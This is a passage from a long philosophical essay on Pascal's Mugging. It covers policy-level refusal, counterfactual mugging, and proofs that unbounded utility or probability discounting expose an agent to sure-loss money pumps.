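Suppose that word gets round and muggers take everything Pascal has, so that L is the whole of an 82-year life, or about 30,000 Utils. If r is one in 10 quadrillion and H is 1,000 quadrillion Utils, he loses 100 Utils in expectation by refusing, far less than 30,000. He should therefore refuse, although in the alley he would have thought it worth giving up a wallet to avoid the same expected loss.

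In this case, exploitability gives the payer a reason to refuse by his own standards. Pascal values happy days exactly as he did before, but he has noticed that his willingness to pay causes most of his losses.

This reason to refuse is limited, however, because muggers can't take more from Pascal than he has, while the harm they can threaten has no limit. If H is a sextillion Utils and r stays the same, refusing loses 100,000 Utils in expectation, and Pascal should go back to paying, even if muggers take his whole life. The policy argument justifies refusing every threat only if r falls at least as fast as H grows. To show this, Pascal would need the same kind of evidence or counting argument that he needed in the alley.

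He might compromise by refusing all threats below 300 quintillion Utils, where the two losses are equal, and paying when the threat is larger. But muggers can just as easily name a larger number, so once they learned of the compromise, they would all threaten more than 300 quintillion, and Pascal would be as exploitable as before. He would still think paying was worthwhile, because one of the threats might be real.

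It is also hard to say how well a reputation for refusing would deter real threateners. The blackmailer chooses her victims carefully because a refusal would ruin her too. A mugger in an alley risks only brief embarrassment, so he may as well try everybody. If he is a fraud, his attempt doesn't harm a refuser. But a powerful being who wanted to hurt people and preferred to have an excuse might seek out refusers, and then Pascal's policy would increase r.

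A policy of refusing is more useful to someone whose utility function has a floor. With Bostrom's credence and a wallet worth 1 Util, a person deciding in the alley can be sure of refusing every threat only if no harm is worse than 10 quadrillion Utils. If she chooses a policy in advance, with the same figures as Pascal for r and L, she can refuse every threat as long as no harm is worse than 300 quintillion Utils, a limit 30,000 times as high.

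### Why offers are different

Pascal's answer to Arnauld, that a gang of muggers was "good news", is correct for offers if the newcomers are as likely to be honest as the first mugger was. By Pascal's reckoning, each of them is worth a surplus of 99 Utils. Refusing would keep them away, as it does with threats, but here he would count that as a loss. (Frauds drawn by his policy would lower his trust, but a larger promise makes up for that.)

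Choosing a policy in advance can even strengthen the case for paying. If real Operators of the Seventh Dimension visit only people who would accept their offers, Pascal gives up his chance of meeting one by adopting a policy of refusing.

Dai illustrates this kind of reasoning with a puzzle known as Counterfactual Mugging. Omega, a being who is good at predicting people, tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, provided he predicts that you would have paid after heads. Assuming he predicts perfectly, a policy of paying is worth

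½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, though, you get nothing for your $100. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory*, the two standard decision theories refuse at that point, although anyone who followed them would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. An updateless agent pays.

The same reasoning leads an agent to refuse a blackmailer and to hand money to Omega. In both cases the agent considers how others will respond to its policy, and it should pay if they reward payers and refuse if they exploit them. However, Omega is honest by assumption, while Pascal has to rely on a stranger's word.

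A mugger can easily make a threat sound like an offer. He might say that he was about to destroy 1,000 quadrillion happy days but will stop in exchange for Pascal's wallet. To tell which it is, Pascal has to ask how he would have fared if the mugger had never come. The proposal is a threat if he would have kept the happy days, and an offer if he would never have had them. A commitment to ignore blackmail gives him no reason to refuse an offer.

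### Planning for mistakes

Pascal's plan to accept every offer that looks good assumes that he will judge each mugger correctly. Russell then works out what Pascal should plan if he expects to make mistakes. Even a small mistake matters, because an offer that is excellent at a credence of 1 in 10^16 can be bad at 1 in 10^19.

Russell's first model has two equally common types of mugger. The evidence of a mugger's appearance supports a 1-in-10^16 chance that he is honest if he is of one type, but only 1 in 10^20 if he is of the other. Pascal can't tell the two types apart, so his estimate is no better than a coin toss. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate, then promises enough happy days to make the offer look worth 1.5 Utils, compared with 1 Util for the wallet.

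Since Pascal's estimate carries no information, the mugger's real chance of being honest is the average of the two probabilities, whichever one Pascal names:

½ × 10⁻¹⁶ + ½ × 10⁻²⁰ = 5.005 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The mugger's promise, however, depends on what Pascal tells him:

| Pascal's estimate | Days promised | What the offer seems worth | What it is worth at the average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 1.5 Utils | about 0.75 Utils |
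| 1 in 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.5 Utils | over 7,500 Utils |

Pascal should therefore plan to refuse if the mugger seems relatively honest and to pay if he seems especially dishonest. Pascal finds this bizarre, but it follows from how the mugger decides how much to promise. When Pascal gives the lower estimate of the mugger's honesty, the mugger promises 10,000 times as many days, although he is no less likely to be honest.

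Pascal objects that if he knows his impressions are worthless, he should ignore them and stick to the average, and can then go back to accepting every offer that looks good. Arnauld agrees that Pascal could probably do this in such a simple case. But real impressions of people are somewhat informative, so Pascal ought to adjust his credence a little for each mugger, and he may adjust it by the wrong amount.

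In Russell's second model, Pascal has some skill and is as likely to guess 10 times too high as 10 times too low. Russell measures the errors in *log odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For a tiny probability, this is almost exactly its power of ten, so 1 in 10^16 becomes −16. Although Pascal's errors are symmetric on this scale, his guesses are too high on average. If the right figure is 1 in 10^15 and he guesses 1 in 10^14, 1 in 10^15 and 1 in 10^16 equally often, his average guess is 3.7 in 10^15.

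Suppose that, before Pascal meets the mugger, his expectations about the right figure follow a bell curve in log odds. It is centred on 1 in 10^20 and has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so he is about 95 per cent sure that the figure lies between 1 in 10^24 and 1 in 10^16. His errors follow a wider bell curve, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. (Russell's text puts the centre of his expectations at 1 in 10^16, but the results he reports fit 1 in 10^20.)

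If Pascal then estimates a 1-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger is honest, that is surprisingly high, and he has probably overestimated. He should plan to divide the estimate by 225. An offer that seems to return 100 times the value of his wallet is then worth less than half of what the wallet is worth, so he should refuse it.

But if his estimate is 1 in 10^20, he should multiply it by about 1,500, and so accept an offer that seems worth only a thousandth of a Util. He should raise the estimate even though it is right at the centre of what he expected, because errors in the two directions don't cancel. If the right figure were equally likely to be 1,000 times higher or 1,000 times lower, the average would be 500 times his estimate.

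These corrections are very sensitive to the starting assumptions. If Pascal's expectations were centred on 1 in 10^16, he should multiply an estimate of 1 in a trillion by about 2.6 and reduce only estimates above about 4 in a trillion. Under the other assumption, he should divide an estimate of 1 in a trillion by 225. Few people could say which assumption fits them better, since hardly anyone has had the chance to check their guesses about probabilities this small.

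Pascal's plan may not protect him at all once muggers learn of it. If he pays only those who look especially dishonest, muggers can dress to look that way. He would then have to stop treating a dishonest appearance as informative and make a new plan, which they could also respond to.

Muggers don't need to go to that much trouble, because Pascal will accept a large enough offer under any plan of this kind. If he divides his estimate by 225, he refuses a 100-fold return but accepts a 1,000-fold one, which is still worth more than four wallets after the correction. If his errors are more widely spread, he should divide by a larger number, but that number is always finite, so the mugger can multiply his promise by a larger one.

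Arnauld finally asks how confident Pascal is about his utilities. This doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't necessarily give Pascal a reason to keep his wallet either. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that he really values happy days as Jacqueline does, with a ceiling of a million Utils, and he averages the two scales. Bostrom's offer is still worth about 50 Utils to him.

### Unlosing agents and better muggers

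AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed an *unlosing agent*, which does not fix its whole utility function in advance. It can start with preferences as muddled as a human's, but its overriding rule is not to lose *pointlessly*. A loss is pointless if it brings no benefit and no possibility of one.

Such an agent may start with circular preferences, but it remembers its past choices, so it notices the circle and stops before paying to go round again. As it faces more choices, it has to settle more of its preferences, and it behaves more and more like an expected utility maximiser.

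Armstrong also describes a version that considers all the choices it expects to face. If this agent expects only a few thousand muggings, it can refuse them all. If it expects an enormous number, and each mugger's honesty is independent of the others', it pays every time, because the results will then very probably be close to the average. At Bostrom's odds, 3,000 payments would give it about 3 chances in 10 trillion of meeting at least one honest mugger, while 10 quadrillion payments would give it a 63 per cent chance.

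The unlosing agent starts paying only when it expects enough muggers. This reverses the usual argument from exploitability, that Pascal shouldn't pay because muggers will keep coming back. In practice the agent would never reach that point, and if it were rich enough to pay 10 quadrillion times, losing one wallet would hardly matter to it.

Armstrong's proposal shows that an agent can refuse the mugger without deciding in advance that its utility function has a ceiling. But it only permits the agent to refuse, and does not show that paying is a mistake. Pascal's payments are not pointless in Armstrong's sense, since each one brings a tiny possibility of a vast benefit, so he could adopt Armstrong's rule and still pay.

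A different argument accepts the payer's reasoning and still concludes that he should never pay. Suppose Pascal has only one wallet, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a later mugger, just as credible as this one, will promise a million times as much. Today's offer is worth 100 Utils. If he keeps the wallet for the later mugger, it is worth

1/1,000 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 100,000 Utils.

He should therefore wait. If he can expect the same of tomorrow's mugger, he should wait again tomorrow, and so on for ever. He then acts like someone who refuses to pay, even though he shares all the payer's beliefs. The argument resembles Hiller and Hasan's reply, which also weighs other possible muggers against the one in the alley.

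This argument works only if paying now would leave Pascal unable to pay later. If he earns a wallet's worth every week, he can pay today's mugger and still have money for the next. It also gives him no reason to refuse a mugger who wants an hour of his time this afternoon, because he can't save that hour for someone else.

Even when it applies, waiting forever is a bad policy by Pascal's own standards. It gains him nothing, while paying the first mugger would have gained him 99 Utils in expectation. If he were immortal and the offers kept growing, there would be no best day to pay, because he could always do better by waiting another day. But Pascal will die, and money saved for a better mugger will be no use to him then. He should hold out for a very good offer while he is young and accept worse ones as he gets older, which would give muggers who understood this a reason to wait until he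 was old before approaching him.

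## Proofs that unbounded utility leads to sure loss

A policy of paying muggers makes Pascal almost certain to lose, but not sure to. Several proofs derive a sure loss in cases where everyone tells the truth and pays what he owes. They apply to anyone who maximises expected utility and whose utility has no upper limit. If the proofs work, Pascal is exploitable in the strict sense because of the way he values happy days.

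### The St Petersburg gamble

Suppose the St Petersburg gamble pays 2^n Utils if the coin first lands heads on toss n. The chance of that is 1/2^n, so each possible prize adds 1 Util to the expected utility:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The total is infinite, although every prize is finite. For Pascal, the prizes are 2 happy days, 4 happy days, 8 happy days and so on. Anybody with unbounded utility can face a gamble like this, because for every n there is some outcome worth at least 2^n to them.

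Pascal values the gamble more than any prize it can give him. Russell and the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs used this to build a money pump. Suppose Pascal holds a ticket for the gamble, and a dealer tells him that it has won 8 days. She offers to swap the 8 days for a ticket to a fresh run of the gamble if he also gives up one day. The new ticket has infinite expected utility and the 8 days do not, so he accepts. He would have accepted whatever the first ticket had won, even a billion days. He therefore knows in advance that he will end up with the same gamble he started with, minus a day.

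This is not yet a sure loss, because the second ticket may win more than the first. The loss becomes sure when Pascal foresees the swap. Before he hears the result, he would rather keep his ticket than have a fresh one minus a day. If he can't trust himself to decline the swap, he will give the dealer half a day to leave without telling him the result, even though the information is free and accurate. He then gets whatever his ticket has won, minus half a day, when he could have listened, declined and kept the whole prize.

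(Expected utility alone can't register this loss, since an infinite total minus half a day is still infinite. Pascal has to notice that he is half a day worse off however the coin lands.)

His sister Jacqueline, whose utility never reaches 1 million, values the gamble at only about 20 Utils. She would swap a prize of 2, 4, 8 or 16 days and keep anything larger. Hearing the result helps her, so she has no reason to pay the dealer to keep quiet.

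### McGee's Dutch book

The philosopher Vann McGee gave a different proof in *An Airtight Dutch Book* (1999), using one coin and infinitely many bets. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* states the bets in pounds; here they are in Utils. Each bet depends on when the coin first lands tails, and is called off if neither of its conditions is met.

| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
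| 1 | 3 if the first tail is on toss 1 | 1 if toss 1 is heads | 3/2 − 1/2 = 1 |
| 2 | 12 if the first tail is on toss 2 | 4 if it is on toss 1 | 12/4 − 4/2 = 1 |
| 3 | 32 if the first tail is on toss 3 | 12 if it is on toss 2 | 32/8 − 12/4 = 1 |
| 4 | 80 if the first tail is on toss 4 | 32 if it is on toss 3 | 80/16 − 32/8 = 1 |

The later bets follow the same pattern, and each has an expected gain of 1 Util, so Pascal accepts them all. Suppose the first tail comes on toss 3. He loses 1 on bet 1, wins 32 on bet 3 and loses 32 on bet 4, for a net loss of 1 Util. If the first tail comes on toss 1, he wins 3 on bet 1 and loses 4 on bet 2. If the coin never lands tails, he loses 1 on bet 1 and the other bets are called off. He loses exactly 1 Util whatever happens.

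*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* outlines the same construction for any infinite sequence of suitable propositions. Each bet again has an expected gain of 1, but taking all of them guarantees a loss.

The connection with Pascal's Mugging is clearest if we stop the sequence early. After 53 bets, Pascal loses 1 Util unless the first tail comes on exactly the 53rd toss, which has about a one in 9 quadrillion chance of happening. If it does, he gains about 486 quadrillion Utils. This is very close to the bargain he made with Bostrom's mugger.

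Bet 54 cancels that prize and places one slightly more than twice as large on the next toss, which is half as likely. Every further bet moves the prize again. After any finite number of bets, Pascal is almost certain to lose but has a good expected gain. Once he has accepted infinitely many bets, he cannot win on any toss.

Lopez-Wild attributes the sure loss to a difference between finite sets of the bets and the complete set. The first n bets together have an expected gain of n, which grows without limit, but the complete set is worth −1. He cites a theorem by the statistician David Freedman that no set of bets can guarantee a loss against ordinary probabilities if their running total always stays within some fixed limit. McGee's stakes have no such limit, which Lopez-Wild calls "obviously unrealistic", since even Las Vegas has a finite amount of money.

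That is a good reply for someone in a casino, but Pascal can't easily use it, because he already grants that the mugger might have unlimited powers, and a bookmaker with such powers could honour every one of McGee's bets.

### Preferring a gamble to itself

A critic might blame these results on the practice of adding up expected utilities. The AI researcher Paul Christiano showed in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) that a contradiction arises even without a utility function. He considers only which gambles a person prefers, and proves that no set of preferences can satisfy all three of these conditions:

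- **Antisymmetry:** the person never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- **Unbounded utilities:** there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. A half chance of the next outcome, and otherwise some fixed baseline, is always better than having the present one for certain.
- **Dominance:** if we replace every possible result of a gamble with something the person prefers, he prefers the new gamble, even if there are infinitely many results.

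The proof is easier to follow if the outcomes are extra happy days. Let the baseline be no extra days, and let the sequence be 1 day, 3 days, 9 days and so on. Pascal holds a gamble with a ½ chance of no extra days, a ¼ chance of 1 day, a ⅛ chance of 3 days, a 1/16 chance of 9 days, and so on.

Now replace each result with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. In place of nothing he gets a half chance of 1 day, in place of 1 day a half chance of 3 days, and in place of 3 days a half chance of 9. Pascal prefers every replacement, so by Dominance he prefers the new gamble. But its chance of 1 day is half of ½, or ¼, its chance of 3 days is half of ¼, or ⅛, and its chance of nothing is

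¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½.

These are the chances he started with, so he prefers the gamble to itself.

Christiano's second result allows for losses as well as gains and needs only a weaker form of Dominance. Under this form, if every gamble in a mixture is better than a given outcome, the mixture must be better than that outcome too, and likewise for worse. Suppose a gamble gives a ½ chance of gaining 1 day, a ¼ chance of losing 3, a ⅛ chance of gaining 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. If Pascal learns the result is either the 1-day gain or the 3-day loss, he expects to lose a third of a day. If he learns it is either the 9-day gain or the 27-day loss, he expects to lose 3 days. Every such pair is worse than nothing, so by Dominance the whole gamble must be too.

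But he can also set the 1-day gain aside and pair the 3-day loss with the 9-day gain, the 27-day loss with the 81-day gain, and so on. Every pair is then better than nothing, and so is the 1-day gain. So the same gamble is both better and worse than nothing, and whether Pascal would pay to take it or pay to get rid of it depends on which pair somebody tells him about.

One reader of Christiano's post objected that regrouping an infinite series isn't safe unless the series converges. That is true, but the proof never adds up utilities. It regroups only probabilities, which add up to 1 in any order.

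A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* makes a better point with the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to sum to plus or minus infinity depending on how one groups the terms. We conclude that the series has no sum, not that there is a largest integer. Similarly, perhaps Pascal should say that some gambles have no value. But he would still have to decide whether to take such a gamble if somebody offered it, and he would have to give up Dominance.

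Christiano thinks that giving up unbounded utilities is by far the easiest way out, but he notes that whether someone's utilities are unbounded depends on what they prefer, which they may not be free to change. Treating all infinitely good gambles as incomparable also avoids the contradiction, but then Pascal would no longer prefer such a gamble with an extra dollar added to every result over the original gamble. Christiano suggested that someone committed to unbounded utilities should stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, though he later became more sympathetic to giving up Dominance.

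### When every choice is an infinite gamble

Pascal can't be certain that he will never be offered a St Petersburg ticket, and any chance above zero of getting a gamble with infinite expected utility also has infinite expected utility. If he thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that an Operator of the Seventh Dimension will someday offer him the gamble, everything he could do today has infinite expected utility.

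Unbounded utility doesn't lead to sure loss by itself. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* imagines someone who values each planet in the universe at 1 Util and puts the chance of exactly n planets at 1 in 2^n. Her utility is unbounded, but its expected value is only 2, because she considers large universes so improbable. This protects her only if she is certain that the probabilities fall that fast. If she gives even a one-in-a-million credence to a theory on which they fall as slowly as in the St Petersburg gamble, her expected utility is infinite.

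The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that an agent who sets its credences roughly as Yudkowsky imagined in 2007 can't avoid this. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), he considers an agent whose hypotheses include every computable function that fits its evidence. Its credence in each one may be very low, but a computer must be able to calculate a positive lower bound for it. If the agent's utility function is also computable and unbounded, the expected utility of trying anything new doesn't converge, meaning the sum never settles on a finite value. A bounded utility function always gives a finite expected utility.

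The proof compares how fast credences can fall with how fast promises can grow. List all computer programs in order, and let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs produces. Short programs can produce enormous numbers, and de Blanc shows that B(j) overtakes every computable function infinitely often. (If some computable function stayed ahead of B for good, one could write a program that produced a larger number than B allows for that program's own place in the list.)

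For each j, there is then a hypothesis that fits all the evidence so far and gives the agent's next action a utility of at least B(j), for good or ill. Its credence can fall only about as fast as some computable function allows. So B(j) outweighs the low credence infinitely often, and each time

credence × utility ≥ 1

in absolute size. A sum with infinitely many terms at least that large can't settle down.

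*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility is unbounded above, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined, and if it is unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined. More observation doesn't help, because some hypotheses will always fit everything the agent has seen and still predict vast utility later. The agent therefore can't use expected utility to choose between policies, but the theorem doesn't describe a loss of any kind, since nobody takes anything from the agent.

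De Blanc's own doubts are mostly about the 2009 version's assumption that the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives. He compares this to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. Bostrom's Pascal, who wants happy days for himself, may fit the assumption fairly well, but someone who worries about Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3 victims doesn't, since she will never perceive them. De Blanc thinks the argument may extend to some other utility functions but doesn't prove it.

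An agent could also escape by considering fewer hypotheses or by having an uncomputable utility function. The leverage penalty offers another way out, because it lets credence fall faster than any computable function of a program's place in the list. De Blanc suggests bounding the utility function may be the simplest option.

### Infinitely many choices

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives the strongest defence of unbounded utility. They argue that Dutch books with infinitely many bets have no force, and illustrate this with an example without probabilities. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. She cares most about staying and next about eating apple. Whichever other pieces she takes, she is better off also taking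 piece 1, since a single piece can't change a finite number into an infinite one. The same holds for every piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

If Eve decides on all the pieces at once, her mistake is to consider them one by one. Her real options are whole sets of pieces, and taking all of them is a terrible choice. Arntzenius and colleagues make the same point about McGee's bets. Accepting ten is better than accepting none, and eleven is better than ten, but accepting all of them is worse than accepting none. There is no best number of bets to accept, so Pascal should pick a large number and stop there.

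This diagnosis also applies to the St Petersburg swap, because Pascal can plan a response to each of the infinitely many results he might hear. If he commits to swapping any prize below 1,024 days and keeping anything larger, he almost doubles his chance of ending up with more than a million days, from about 1 in 524,000 to about 1 in 262,000, for a fee of one day. A higher cut-off would be even better by his standards, but if he swaps every prize, he just loses a day.

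Both solutions require Eve to stick to her plan. If she has to decide about the pieces one at a time and can't influence her later choices, she will always have a reason to take the next piece. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to get herself expelled, and say that people like her are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Her ability to bind herself also has to be extremely reliable. If she had an independent one-in-10-million chance of slipping and taking each later piece, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

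McGee anticipated the objection that nobody has time for infinitely many bets. In a passage that *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes, he grants that the example has no practical importance for mortals, but he wants a standard of rationality that would be safe to follow even for someone who faced infinitely many choices.

Some sure losses from unbounded utility take fewer bets. In an example from Arntzenius and colleagues, two friends agree to share their winnings and go into separate rooms. An official tells one friend the value of ticket A and the other the value of ticket B. A lottery sets the values so that, whatever either ticket is worth, the other is worth more on average. For instance, if A is worth $4, B is worth $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, an average of about $4.57.

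Each friend may pay a cent to exchange the value he has heard for the value of the other ticket. If dollars measure utility for both friends, each has a good reason to pay. But the two exchanges cancel out, so together the friends lose two cents whatever the tickets are worth. They could agree beforehand to decline, but when the time came each would still expect to gain by paying. The argument requires a lottery with prizes of unlimited size, but only two decisions, one by each friend.

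A ceiling on utility protects people against this lottery and the St Petersburg swap, but not against infinitely many choices. Eve's apple is finite, and her reasons for taking each piece would be the same if her utility were bounded. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Trust in Bayes*, his reply to McGee. If a man's utility can't exceed the value of $1, someone can offer him 75 cents tomorrow for his 50 cents today, then 87.5 cents the day after for his 75 cents, and so on. He accepts every trade, so he never gets any money.

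*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) handles this kind of case by requiring utility functions to be continuous. It gives an example without continuity in which an agent should certainly take a particular action at some point, but always does better by waiting one more step.

The infinite sequences are weak evidence against unbounded utility in particular, because people with bounded utility have the same problem. The swap and the two tickets are better evidence because they lead to a sure loss in a few steps, and only for people with unbounded utility.

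### What the proofs mean for one finite offer

If the swap shows that Pascal is irrational, then some values are irrational when combined with expected utility theory. The reply that paying depends on what a person values would then not hold for all values. A follower of Hume could accept this, because the fault is an inconsistency among Pascal's preferences.

Pascal can't easily dismiss the swap as a trick with infinities. Philosophers often defend the axioms behind his decision rule, such as Independence, by showing that anyone who violates them is open to a money pump. Russell and Isaacs argue that much the same reasoning supports versions of the axioms for gambles with infinitely many prizes, and Pascal violates those versions. If he rejects the reasoning for these gambles, he needs to explain why he trusts it for gambles with finitely many prizes.

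Arntzenius and colleagues describe Methuselah, a fanatic about extra years of life, who would prefer even a tiny chance of enough extra years to a guaranteed dollar. They find his preferences perfectly coherent and think it would be nice if decision theory could accommodate him. His preferences do seem consistent as long as each gamble has only one prize.

Bostrom's mugger offers a single, finite prize, which isn't enough on its own to lock Pascal into a sure loss. The proofs require at most that his utility have some ceiling, not that he refuse the offer. With a ceiling of 20 quadrillion Utils, he would still pay the mugger, but McGee's bookmaker would run out of large enough prizes after about 48 bets and could no longer make Pascal's loss certain.

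The proofs are a bigger problem for Pascal's reason for paying. He paid because 100 Utils is more than 1, but if he has any chance of meeting a St Petersburg gamble, both options have infinite expected utility, so he can't use expected utility to choose between them. He could answer that his chance of meeting the gamble is the same whether or not he pays, so he may ignore it and compare the rest, which favours paying by 99 Utils.

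That reasoning works only if paying makes no difference to Pascal's chance of getting the infinite gamble. If handing over his wallet made the gamble even slightly less likely, the loss would outweigh the 99 Utils and everything else the mugger could promise him. Pascal would then have to ignore the 1,000 quadrillion days and ask which choice was more likely to bring him a St Petersburg ticket.

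## How people who refuse can be exploited too

Pascal could escape both the mugger and the St Petersburg gamble by ignoring very improbable outcomes. Suppose his other sister, Gilberte, values happy days exactly as he does but treats any probability below 1 in 100,000 as zero. She keeps her wallet whatever the mugger promises. In the St Petersburg gamble, she counts only the first 16 tosses, so she values it at 16 Utils.

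Gilberte's rule is called *probability discounting*. Beckstead and Thomas trace it to a 1714 letter in which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that very small probabilities "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". More recently, the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it, as has Kaj Sotala in the essay *Probabilities Small Enough to Ignore*. The rule is appealing because Gilberte doesn't have to put a ceiling on the value of life, and she can agree with her brother about how likely the mugger is to be honest.

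But refusing is a policy too, and a clever opponent can look for ways to make money from it.

### Twenty bets on one die

In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Gwern imagines a friend who treats any probability of 1 in 20 or less as zero. You offer him a bet on a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, you pay him a penny, and if it lands on 20, he pays you "one bazillion dollars". He ignores the 20, so he thinks he can't lose, and he will play as often as you like.

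In Gwern's example, you win everything your friend owns on the fifth roll, which would be lucky. A 20 ruins the friend, and the chance of rolling one is about 23 per cent within five rolls, just over half within 14, and 99.4 per cent within 100. So the friend is almost certain to lose. Pascal is in the same position with his muggers, but one honest mugger would repay him many times over, while the friend can gain at most a dollar from 100 rolls.

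Lowering the threshold doesn't help the friend, because you can use a die with more sides. That can even make his odds worse. On a 100-sided die, 10 faces might pay him a penny while each of the other 90 costs him a different ruinous sum. If he treats each sum as a separate outcome, he ignores all 90, because each has only a 1% chance.

A small change to the original game makes his loss certain. Someone offers him 20 separate bets on a single roll of the 20-sided die. The first pays him a penny unless the die lands on 1, in which case he loses $1,000. The second does the same for 2, and so on up to 20. He ignores the losing face of each bet, so he accepts them all. Whatever he rolls, he wins 19 pennies and loses $1,000, for a net loss of $999.81.

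This is a Dutch book in the strict sense, and it requires neither an infinite series of bets nor deception. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes exploitation as a guaranteed loss to a bookie who knows no more than the agent does, and Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) imposes the same condition. The person who sells these 20 bets meets that condition, unlike the mugger, who knows he is lying.

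Yoaav Isaacs raised a related objection, arguing that Smith's proposal would permit someone to take an arbitrarily high risk for an arbitrarily small reward.

### Judging a whole course of action

The friend can reply that he should have considered the 20 bets together. Together they lose him $999.81 with probability 1, and no threshold would discount that loss. The same reply applies to the repeated game, since a 99.4 per cent chance of ruin over 100 rolls is too high to discount. A defender of discounting can therefore apply the threshold to a whole course of action instead of to each bet.

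This fits ordinary prudence. Suppose driving without a seat belt adds a one-in-a-million chance of death to each trip. Gilberte would ignore that risk on any single trip, but over 40,000 trips it comes to about 4 per cent, so never wearing a belt looks like a bad policy to her. She can still refuse every mugger, because even 10,000 payments would give her only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of meeting an honest one.

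Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from series of decisions. He argues that anyone who considers the whole series, and isn't extremely averse to risk, would want us to maximise expected value every time. That is persuasive when the series is long enough for the good results to turn up, but Kosonen gives an example in which it is too short. Every 50 years, Satan offers humanity a coin toss, with an astronomical number of happy planets on heads and 50 years of torture for everyone on tails. The coin is so biased that even if people accept all 20 million of his offers, the chance of ever seeing heads is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts on humanity's behalf, and a billion years of torture almost certainly follow. Maximising expected utility in this case is overwhelmingly likely to turn out worse than refusing, and so is a policy of paying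 muggers.

Considering the whole course of action thus solves the problem with the die, but not with every pump. Suppose a dealer is about to toss a fair coin for Gilberte. If it lands tails, she gets nothing. If it lands heads, she can choose between one extra happy day for certain and a 1-in-60,000 chance of a billion days.

If the coin lands heads, she will choose the long shot, because 1 in 60,000 is above her threshold and a billion days are worth a great deal to her. But before the toss, her chance of the billion days is only 1 in 120,000, which she ignores. Since she can foresee what she will choose, her position now seems worthless to her. The dealer offers to remove the long shot for a tenth of a day. She accepts, because that would leave her with an even chance of one day, worth half a day, less the fee.

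Gilberte could have had the same 50% chance of a day for free by turning the dealer down and then choosing the certain day if the coin landed heads. Instead, she ends up a tenth of a day worse off however the coin lands. This is a money pump by Gustafsson's definition, because she pays for something she could have kept for free even though she knew in advance what choices she would face.

The pump works because Gilberte violates the Independence axiom. She prefers the long shot to the certain day, but she prefers a 50% chance of the day to a 50% chance of the long shot. Kosonen considers money pumps based on Independence a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to discount small probabilities.

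If Gilberte applies her threshold to complete plans, the best plan is to refuse the dealer and take the certain day on heads. She avoids the fee if she can keep to this plan. But once the coin has landed heads, she has a 1-in-60,000 chance of a billion days, and by her own rule that chance is worth having. Turning it down because the coin *might* have landed tails is strange. To do so, Gilberte would have to deny that the rational choice at any moment depends only on what the agent can still reach, a principle Gustafsson first assumes and later defends.

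She would also have to say when her course of action began. If it began at her birth, the chance that she would meet this dealer was far below 1 in 100,000. A plan made then would have ignored both prizes, along with nearly every other specific opportunity in her life.

The LessWrong post *Why you must maximize expected utility* considers another defence, which is to violate an axiom only in situations where nobody can exploit the violation. Gilberte could ignore tiny chances when she meets a mugger and count them when she meets a dealer. This is not contradictory, but the value of a long shot would then depend on whom she had met, which has no obvious connection with the happy days at stake.

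### Which outcomes to ignore

To apply a threshold, Gilberte has to decide what counts as one outcome. Beckstead and Thomas consider an even chance of 10 years of happy life. If the 10 years count as a single outcome, its probability is far above her threshold. But they could go in countless slightly different ways, each of which may be too improbable for her to count. If she treats each way as a separate outcome, she would give the offer no value, which is plainly wrong.

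Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that a person who ignores improbable outcomes will also be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same risk. Gilberte, for example, would not pay a cent to reduce a 1-in-200,000 risk of death to 1 in 2 billion.

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, starts from gambles with only improbable outcomes, none of which should be ignored, such as a raffle with a million tickets and a million different prizes. The discounter needs a procedure for distinguishing these gambles from muggings. Cibinel argues that the procedure will either give fanatical verdicts as bad as those of the ordinary theory or produce circular preferences.

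The fanatical verdicts could arise if Gilberte counts improbable outcomes whenever a gamble contains no others. The mugger can then combine his promise with a raffle in which each of a million tickets wins a different number of grains of rice. Every outcome is now below her probability threshold, so she counts them all, including the 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

The 20 bets show how a circle of preferences could arise. Suppose the friend compares two options at a time and ignores any difference that appears on only one face of the die. He prefers one bet to none, two bets to one, and so on up to 20, because each new bet wins him a penny on 19 faces and loses money on only one, which he ignores. But he prefers no bets to 20, since 20 bets lose him $999.81 whichever face comes up.

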